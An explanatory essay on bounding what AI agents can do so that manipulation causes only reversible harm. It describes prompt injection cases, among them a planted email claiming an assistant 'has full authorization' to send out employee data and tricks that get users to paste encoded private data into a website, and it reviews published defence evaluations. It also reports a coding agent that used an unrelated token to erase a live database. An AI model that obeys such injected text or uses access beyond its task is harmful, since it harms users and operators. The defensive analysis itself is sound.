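# Designing AI agents so that manipulation causes only reversible harm

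## How AI agents act and how they can be manipulated

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, together with the software that executes the calls. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, handle email and buy supplies. While doing this work, an agent reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that deploys it) wrote, and some of that text comes from people who want the agent to do something else. Manipulation here means using text an agent reads to make it do something its user or operator did not want.

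Developers filter what models read and train them to resist manipulation. They also limit what a manipulated agent can do, because they assume some attempts will succeed. These limits draw on older ideas in computer security and on the way businesses treat employees who handle money. They are meant to keep the harm small or let people reverse it, while the agent still does useful work.

### The agent loop

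Suppose someone types to an email assistant: "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning." The software sends this request to the model with a list of available tools, such as one that searches the inbox and one that makes bank payments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and the words to search for. The software runs the search and adds the text of the plumber's email to the conversation. The model now has the invoice in its input and produces a second tool call, which names the payment tool, an amount and an account number. The software makes the payment and adds the bank's confirmation to the conversation. The model then writes a short message to the user, and because that message contains no tool call, the loop ends.

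The model never contacts the bank itself. The AI company Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers, that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software receives the model's request, runs the operation and sends back the result. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code, which can block it.

The results, however, come back as more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, appends each tool's output to the existing prompt and queries the model again with the longer version. Codex labels the items in the prompt with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight each should carry, but these labels only guide the model. The user's instruction and the plumber's email still arrive in one stream of text, and nothing in that stream prevents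 the model from treating a sentence in the email as an instruction. According to Bolin, the agent may also make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. In that time, it can read a lot of outside text and take many actions that nobody observes.

An agent's action space is the set of actions that the surrounding software lets it carry out. The assistant above can read any email and pay any sum to any account, which is a large action space for a small task. Action spaces are growing. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which act on the world. They rightly count reading as an action too, because an agent cannot leak a salary file that it cannot open.

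### Three routes of manipulation

The most direct way to manipulate an agent is through conversation with it. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, employees used the workplace chat to persuade Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Newer models ran the shop better, but employees could still mislead them. During a vote on a name for the shop's chief-executive agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed a suggestion from a colleague named Mihir. Claudius accepted this and then announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

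*Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) by testing customer-service chatbots. Many of these chatbots can email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire posed as a genuine customer and typed a simple instruction that got a chatbot to send what was in effect a phishing email from the company's own trusted address.

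Manipulation can also come through third-party content that the agent processes, such as a web page or an email. An attack that places instructions for the agent in such content is called a prompt injection. In the plumber example, an attacker could send a look-alike invoice saying that the plumber's bank details have changed. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, OpenAI, 2026) reproduces a real example that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine office follow-up about a restructuring. Among the action items is a claim that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, followed by a request to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

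Most prompt injections on the open web in early 2026 were crude. Google's security teams searched an archive of billions of public pages and mostly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained a command for the agent to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists others that tried to steer search results or extract secret access keys. Malicious injections still increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

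A third route for manipulation is through other agents. Agents already trade real goods with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents acting for the company's employees bargained for a week and made 186 deals, including one for a snowboard. Agents also work in teams, where one retrieves information and another acts on it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit such a team by compromising an agent with few privileges. That agent passes a forged message to one with more privileges, which accepts it as legitimate and executes it.

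Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how much one agent can influence another's decisions. In three of their test environments, one agent submitted a request and a second agent reviewed it against a written policy. The requests concerned the use of personal data, code with a security flaw, and a draft research report, and each contained grounds for rejection. Instructing the first agent to deceive the reviewer raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 19 points for instructions to persuade and about 6 for instructions to coerce. Part of each rise comes from persistence, because the manipulating agent could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that the threat had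 no bearing on their assessment. Reviewers did not resist false statements of fact in this way, so a reviewer that resists open pressure may still be easy to deceive.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gave computer security a name for this kind of failure long before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and a user could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on language use and wrote them to a file named (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files in SYSX.

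The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the user who ran it and the company, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody other than its programmers widened the compiler's permissions. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who has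 no capability for the billing file then cannot pass one to the compiler.

Some agent failures fit this pattern exactly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and it complies. As Hardy's story suggests, the remedy is to check the request against the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

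Prompt injection is harder to prevent than the classical confused deputy problem. The user in the plumber example is allowed to pay money out of the account, so a permissions check would let the fraudulent payment through. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the classical problem is uncertainty about whom the deputy serves, while the agent's problem is uncertainty about what that person intended. A language model has to infer the intention from text, some of which the attacker wrote.

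The software that runs an agent's tool calls often doesn't check them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three widely available toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools the model can call, but none of them, by default, checks the values in a call, such as the destination account, against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's default software executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The same call failed once a separate check, a few lines of ordinary code, compared the account with a list that the operator had written and the model could not alter. The bad call was supplied by hand, so the test doesn't measure how often models produce one.

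### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's security engineers describe such attacks with two terms from software analysis. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the plumber example, the source is the inbox, since anyone can write to it, and the sink is the payment tool. An attack needs both. An outsider would have no way to manipulate an assistant that read only its user's own words, even if it could make payments, and would gain nothing by manipulating one that could read everything but take no action.

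Removing sources is seldom practical, because an agent usually needs to read outside text to do its job. Sinks are easier to restrict but easy to overlook. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) gives an example in which the sink is the user. An attacker injects instructions for the model to find private data, encode it so that it looks like gibberish, report an error, and ask the user to paste the code into a certain website to recover lost work. Because the user passes the data to the attacker, the agent only has to talk to its user, which almost every agent must be free to do.

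### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker, who acts for an employer, can issue refunds and gift cards, and deals with strangers all day. A customer may falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm unless one is paid. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually get around them. Other systems therefore cap the refunds each customer can receive and flag suspicious emails, which limits how much money the company can lose when a worker is deceived. Shadwell and Spânu recommend asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position, and then building those.

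They prefer this to filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious. A well-made injection contains no text that marks it as malicious, and detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

The comparison with a clerk is a good one, except that copies of a model share the same weights. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many. An operator who allows each agent a tolerable loss therefore has to multiply that loss by the number of agents running to estimate the possible total.

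### The argument for bounding what agents can do

Willison had already made the core of this argument in 2023, when he advised designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and to make sure the damage is limited. The full argument has four premises.

1. Some manipulation will succeed.
2. A deceived agent can do no more than its action space allows.
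3. Designers can bound that space so that whatever goes wrong is reversible or small.
4. Enough useful work remains inside the bounds.

If all four hold, an operator can deploy an agent that will sometimes be fooled and still keep the resulting harm within limits chosen in advance.

The first premise has wide support, including from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The second is in a sense true by definition, but the designer can be wrong about what the action space contains. The companies whose chatbots De Ceukelaire tested presumably did not think of a transcript button as a way to send phishing mail. Willison's example shows that an agent limited to harmless tools may still get a person to do the harmful part.

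The argument depends mostly on the third premise. It is plausible for a payment that a bank can claw back, but much less so for a secret, because a stranger who has learned it can't be made to forget it. The fourth premise is in tension with the third, because the safest agent is one that can do nothing. Project Vend offers a little encouragement. Anthropic withheld the payment interface from Claudius so that a human would check every purchase, and the shop still largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. But the shop was small, and its agents needed a great deal of human support.

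This reasoning applies whatever made the agent go wrong. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a check on the action stops a bad call whether it came from an injected email or a hidden flaw that someone planted in the model during training. The same is true of honest mistakes. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume that held the company's live database. Nobody had tricked the agent, but a token valid only for the staging environment would still have prevented the deletion.

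## Can manipulation be eliminated?

If developers could build a model that no text could manipulate, most of the case for limiting what agents can do would disappear. Operators would still want some protection against honest mistakes, but could otherwise give an agent a payment tool and let it work. This possibility is worth taking seriously because three models resisted every attack in a July 2026 test of 720 attempts.

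### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Instructions and outside text are part of the same sequence. Labels can mark which is which, but they only guide the model and don't guarantee that it will treat the two differently.

Older software had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Many websites store data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command, which is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

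In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database because the engine processes them differently, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking some text as data, or training the model to rank instructions above it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The owners of Hardy's compiler could repair it, but the owners of a language model can only make its confusion rarer or less damaging. Where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

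Models receive instructions and data in one stream, which rules out one kind of guarantee against manipulation but doesn't determine how often they will fail. An office clerk also gets both the boss's instructions and strangers' letters as writing, and most clerks tell them apart most of the time. A model might learn to do this so well that it almost never fails. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, which leaves room for this possibility.

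### Two impossibility results

Two groups of researchers tried in 2026 to turn this kind of argument into mathematics. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function D that takes each prompt and may rewrite it before the model sees it. They give every prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's response departs from what is acceptable, and they count a prompt as safe if its score is below some threshold τ. A designer would like the wrapper to have three properties:

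- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so that D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, safe or not.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three. They assume that the score varies continuously, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning roughly that it doesn't fall into separate pieces.

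The proof uses a series of safe prompts that approach a prompt on the boundary, where the score equals τ. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged because it preserves utility. Since it is also continuous, it must leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. That prompt scores exactly τ, which is not below τ, so the wrapper is not complete.

Letting through a single prompt on the boundary is a very small failure. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues also need the score to climb steeply from the boundary into unsafe territory. The slope must exceed ℓ(K + 1), where K limits how fast the rewrites can change from one prompt to the next and ℓ limits how much the score changes per unit of rewriting. They report slopes this steep in two models.

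Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics step by step, so any doubt is about the assumptions. Most real defences break the assumption of continuity. A filter that blocks suspicious messages isn't continuous, because changing one word can turn a pass into a block. The introduction lists input classifiers among the paper's targets, but a page later the theorem exempts discrete classifiers. It also exempts training the model to resist, changing its architecture, checking its outputs and having people review them. The paper has a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't need continuity, but it shows only that a complete wrapper must give the same output for two different prompts. A wrapper that replaced every malicious email with a blank page would do this while losing no information except the attacks.

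Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, look inside the model instead. Their result covers any system that meets three conditions:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text go through the same internal processing. In particular, the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in the same way whatever its source.
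2. Nothing in the architecture enforces a record of where each token came from that an attacker cannot forge.
3. The decisions that matter for security, such as whether to call a tool, come out of this shared processing.

Pant and colleagues argue that no mechanism working only inside the shared processing can guarantee semantic-faithful control. This security property requires that two untrusted texts that mean the same thing for the task, such as a request and its translation, lead to the same security decisions.

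The argument starts with how accurately anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of those numbers for the two kinds of text. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so the error can be zero only if they never overlap. At the first stage they do overlap, because the word "pay" has the same embedding in an instruction as in an email. Attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its input, then carries information from untrusted text into the computation that produces the model's decisions. Finally, the same thing can be written in an unlimited number of ways, and a finite amount of training can't certify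 that the model will treat them all alike.

The proof rules out a guarantee of security, but a model could still have a very low failure rate. After the first stage, a model mixes each token with its context and could in principle separate trusted from untrusted text almost entirely. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that some overlap remains there. Their security property, semantic-faithful control, also doesn't protect against false information. An email that falsely announces new bank details for the plumber differs in meaning from one that doesn't, so a model could satisfy the property perfectly and still pay the thief.

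The theorem does not cover three designs. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. Another blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts of the model that make security decisions. In the third, a program outside the model controls which tool calls may run, as in Mellafe Zuvic's check of payout accounts against a list. Bounded design relies on such programs, although they can't determine whether the user wanted a particular payment to an account on the list.

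### Twelve defences, none of which held

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the 12 held. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

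Inventors had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of attacks, many written to beat earlier models, or against general-purpose attack software that they ran without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues got different results because they let the attacker study each defence and keep trying. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but the adaptive attacker beat both more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

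The study is a limited guide to deployed agents. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, whereas companies now layer several. They also gave their attackers ample computing power and deliberately did not consider how much each break would cost, which matters a good deal to someone attacking for profit. Still, a dozen earlier near-zero results did not hold up, so the first thing to ask about a new one is who chose the attacks.

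### The evidence that models can resist

By mid-2026 much better results had appeared. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex, using the latest public versions as of July 17, 2026. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as leaked private data, financial fraud or stolen passwords.

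None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions. When Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models in a mode that skips permission checks, 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time (137 of 720) in its Full Access mode.

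Several details affect how much the comparison between companies can be trusted. Anthropic paid for the test. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the protections in each company's browser extension were not tested. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published. However, the model settings did not obviously favour Claude, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at a level described only as high. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which might have made them more effective against other Claude models than against OpenAI's.

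System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks drawn from public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. (Version 5.2 followed in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

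Models have quickly become harder to manipulate. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 card, reports that browser attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 when the models had no safeguards. In a later browser test with different scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%), and none succeeded with auto mode on.

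OpenAI's own figures are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol hidden in material that the agent processes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies that about 2.9% of such attacks succeeded against its successor. However, attacks on the earlier model succeeded about five times as often in Trajectory Labs' Full Access test as in OpenAI's tests. An attack success rate can change a lot when the model, the set of attacks or the setup changes.

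### What a small rate adds up to

Even a 0.09% success rate matters, because agents read a great deal of text and can face many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0009 and n = 1,000, the chance is about 59%. An attacker would need around 770 attempts for a 50% chance.

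Older data show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks beat that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets evidently kept resisting however often the attacker tried. Successes can also be concentrated in one weak spot. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If successes fell at random across the scenarios, the odds against that would be about 38,000 to one.

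For an operator, how successes cluster can matter more than the average success rate. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to 1,000 agents, and such emails succeed 0.09% of the time on average. If every email has a 0.09% chance with every agent, the attacker has a 59% chance of deceiving at least one agent but is unlikely to deceive more than two. If instead nine emails in 10,000 work on every agent and the rest never work, the attacker has only a 0.09% chance of any success, but a successful email deceives all 1,000 agents. The expected number of deceived agents is 0.9 in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous because attackers can test emails on their own copy of the agent and send only one that works. Agents that run on the same model are probably closer to the second case.

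The same reasoning applies to the finding of zero successes in 720 attempts. If the true success rate were 0.4%, there would still be about a one in 18 chance of seeing no successes in 720 independent attempts, so the test can't rule out that rate by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The 720 attempts may also not be independent, because they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test has closer to 72 independent observations and can't rule out a rate of about 4%.

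The result is also weak evidence about auto mode. If each attempt had a 0.09% chance of success, a model with no automated reviewer would have a better than even chance of resisting all 720. Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 is better evidence that the reviewer helps, because the reviewer prevented all 29 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

The zero result shows that attackers can't expect attacks that beat an older Claude model to work often on a newer one in auto mode. Most injections on the open web are cruder than these, so the result applies to much of what an agent is likely to meet on an ordinary day.

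### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations assume that the next attack comes from the same pool as the tested ones, but a determined attacker has no reason to stay within that pool. The attacks in Trajectory Labs' evaluation were finalized before testing, and nobody revised the ones that failed.

The system card for Fable 5.1 shows how improving an attacker can change test results. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The firm recently trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with reasoning turned on and no special protection against prompt injection.

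| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

With the same scenarios and models, the rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, so anyone who read only the first column would have badly misjudged that model.

Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which scan the results of tool calls for planted instructions, lowered the second column to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and 18.21% for Opus 5. Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in all 40 against Opus 5. A defence that stops four attempts in five can therefore still fail in nearly every scenario if the attacker can keep trying.

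A separate safety filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the unprotected test came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, although the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. In any case, an operator deploys the whole system, including the older model.

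Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade practises on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, since an attacker can practise on a personal copy without alerting the eventual victim. About three weeks after Anthropic published the zero in 720 result, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time.

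OpenAI has also moved away from fixed tests. Its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so it trained a model to find new attacks, according to *GPT-Red* (2026). This should make its agents harder to manipulate, because developers can find and fix weaknesses before release. But a low attack success rate then measures resistance only to the best attacker the developer has built so far. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's coverage of Opus 5.

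It is therefore still reasonable to assume that some manipulation will succeed, though this assumption is narrower than it was in 2023. No theorem shows that every agent must fail often, and the best agents now resist most attacks that were not designed for them. But nobody has demonstrated an agent that reads untrusted text and withstands an attacker who studies it and keeps trying. Operators should plan for successful manipulation to be rare on most days but possibly come in bursts when an attacker finds a method that works.

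Lower success rates make the remaining harm easier to limit. If an operator's agents receive 10,000 hostile messages in a year, the operator should expect an average of 583 successes at a 5.83% rate and nine at 0.09%, whether or not the attempts are independent. If no deceived agent can lose more than $50, nine successes would lose the operator at most $450, which many businesses would accept as an ordinary expense. But the low rate offers little protection if one of the nine successes could get an agent to send out the customer database.

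## What makes a harm reversible

Whether an operator can tolerate nine successful attacks a year depends largely on whether anyone can repair the damage. Most agent actions fall between a recoverable payment and a leaked secret in how reversible their harm is. An operator who wants an agent to act alone only where mistakes are repairable needs a definition of reversible harm precise enough to identify those actions.

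### Putting things back exactly

The simplest definition is that an action is reversible if a second action undoes it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, state this as an equation. Write exec(a) for the change that an action a makes to the world. The action is reversible if there is another action, a⁻¹, such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

where id is the change that leaves everything as it was. In words, doing a and then a⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing. Creating a file passes this test, because deleting the file undoes it. Deleting a file usually fails. Once the file has gone, the folder looks the same whatever the file contained, so nothing that remains indicates what to write back.

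The equation doesn't tell an operator how to find out whether a suitable a⁻¹ exists. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions that someone can check. An action is exactly restorable if:

1. a version history, or a copy made beforehand, holds the full prior state;
2. the acting party already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help;
3. no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

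Suppose an attacker gets a shop's agent to cut the price of a bicycle on the shop's website from $900 to $9. If the site keeps old versions of its pages, the old price is on record. If only a manager has the authority to roll pages back, the harm lasts until the manager acts. And if a customer has already ordered at $9, rolling back the page won't cancel the order. An audit log would help the shop work out what happened, but a record alone meets only one of the three conditions.

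### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by how fully someone could repair the effects. The table gives the criterion for each class, an example, and how much freedom they suggest giving an agent.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a calendar | Act alone |
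| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions above | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Locking a colleague out of an account | Ask every time |
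| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. An unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes describe calls that work as requested, so they don't cover a tool that malfunctions.

The class also depends on the details of the call and on the system around the tool. Editing a private file is R1 only if the software has confirmed that it saved a copy first. If the save fails, the edit gets the class it would have had without the copy. Bounded design can therefore include making some irreversible actions reversible by adding a backup, as well as choosing actions that are already reversible. Disclosure is the exception. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower an action's class for a documented reason, but never while the action still discloses something.

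### Why a high share of reversible tools proves little

Zhai and colleagues use four classes instead of five. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions satisfy the equation above. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a follow-up can leave things in an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket and pays the fee. Irreversible actions have no such follow-up, or only one with a prohibitive cost. These four classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4.

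An action is formally idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. This condition is too weak to ensure that harm is reversible, because deleting a file meets it and the file is still gone. The description in words, that the action doesn't change the world, is the one to use.

Zhai and colleagues designed their scheme for users who change their minds while an agent is working. An agent that has only drafted the invitations can switch from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue at almost no cost, but one that has already paid the restaurant may not be able to. To measure how easily an agent can adapt, they define a reversibility ratio:

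ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of available tools)

They infer that an agent taking n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)n that it can't undo without effort or loss. This follows only if the tools that take such actions make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as of its list of tools. An agent with one tool for reading email and one for sending it has a ratio of 0.5, but it may read fifty messages for each one it sends.

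Treating the ratio as a measure of safety would be a worse mistake. Suppose an assistant has 20 tools, 19 of which only read or make restorable changes, while the last can send email to anyone. Its ratio is 0.95, but an attacker who wants to steal data needs only the email tool. If the designer adds 80 tools for reading, the ratio rises to 0.99, yet the assistant becomes more dangerous because it can leak more data.

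A safety measure should therefore depend on the worst available action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does something close to this for sequences of calls. Before a call runs, the software looks for a series of steps that would undo it and scores each step between 0 and 1, with 0 for anything irreversible. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. The software refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

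This strictness can make an agent less useful. Kang and colleagues tested the software with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task reward, a measure of how well the agent did its job, improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It rose from 0.29 to 0.47 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on airline tasks, but fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for the larger gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks. Weaker agents gained most, perhaps because more of their blocked calls were mistakes.

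### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker tricks an agent into announcing a secret merger on the company's public page. Deleting the post restores the page exactly, but the people who read it still know about the merger. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. This rule is cautious, since someone might delete the post before anyone reads it, but an operator can rarely prove that nobody read it.

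Waghmare and Sufi are less strict about notifications that an action sends as a by-product. If moving a meeting also emails the guests, they classify the action by whether someone can move the meeting back. This leaves a gap, because an attacker who can get the agent to write stolen data into the meeting's title can send that data to any guest. The chatbots that emailed transcripts to customers failed in a similar way. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended and incidental disclosure needs clearer guidance.

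Zhai and colleagues give an email followed by a correction as an example of a compensable action, while Waghmare and Sufi would class an email to an outsider as R4. Which classification is right depends on what the email contains. If an agent gives a supplier the wrong delivery date, a correction an hour later probably repairs all the harm. If it sends the supplier the company's payroll, a correction is useless and may draw attention to an attachment that the supplier hadn't opened. A user who changes plans halfway through a task usually knows what sort of email the agent has sent, but after a manipulation the attacker has chosen the content. A designer should therefore classify an email tool by the worst email it could send.

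When a password leaks, the disclosure is permanent, but the operator can still prevent most of the later harm by changing the password, which makes the old one useless. Whatever the thief did before the change, such as copying the inbox, is a separate harm. Access keys and card numbers can also be cancelled, because their value depends on a system that the operator or a bank controls. Nobody can cancel a medical record or a home address, so if an agent has to handle secrets, it is much better to give it ones that somebody can cancel.

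A promise is easy to withdraw until someone relies on it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked a full-price flight the same day and a return flight five days later. When Moffatt applied for the discount, the airline wouldn't pay.

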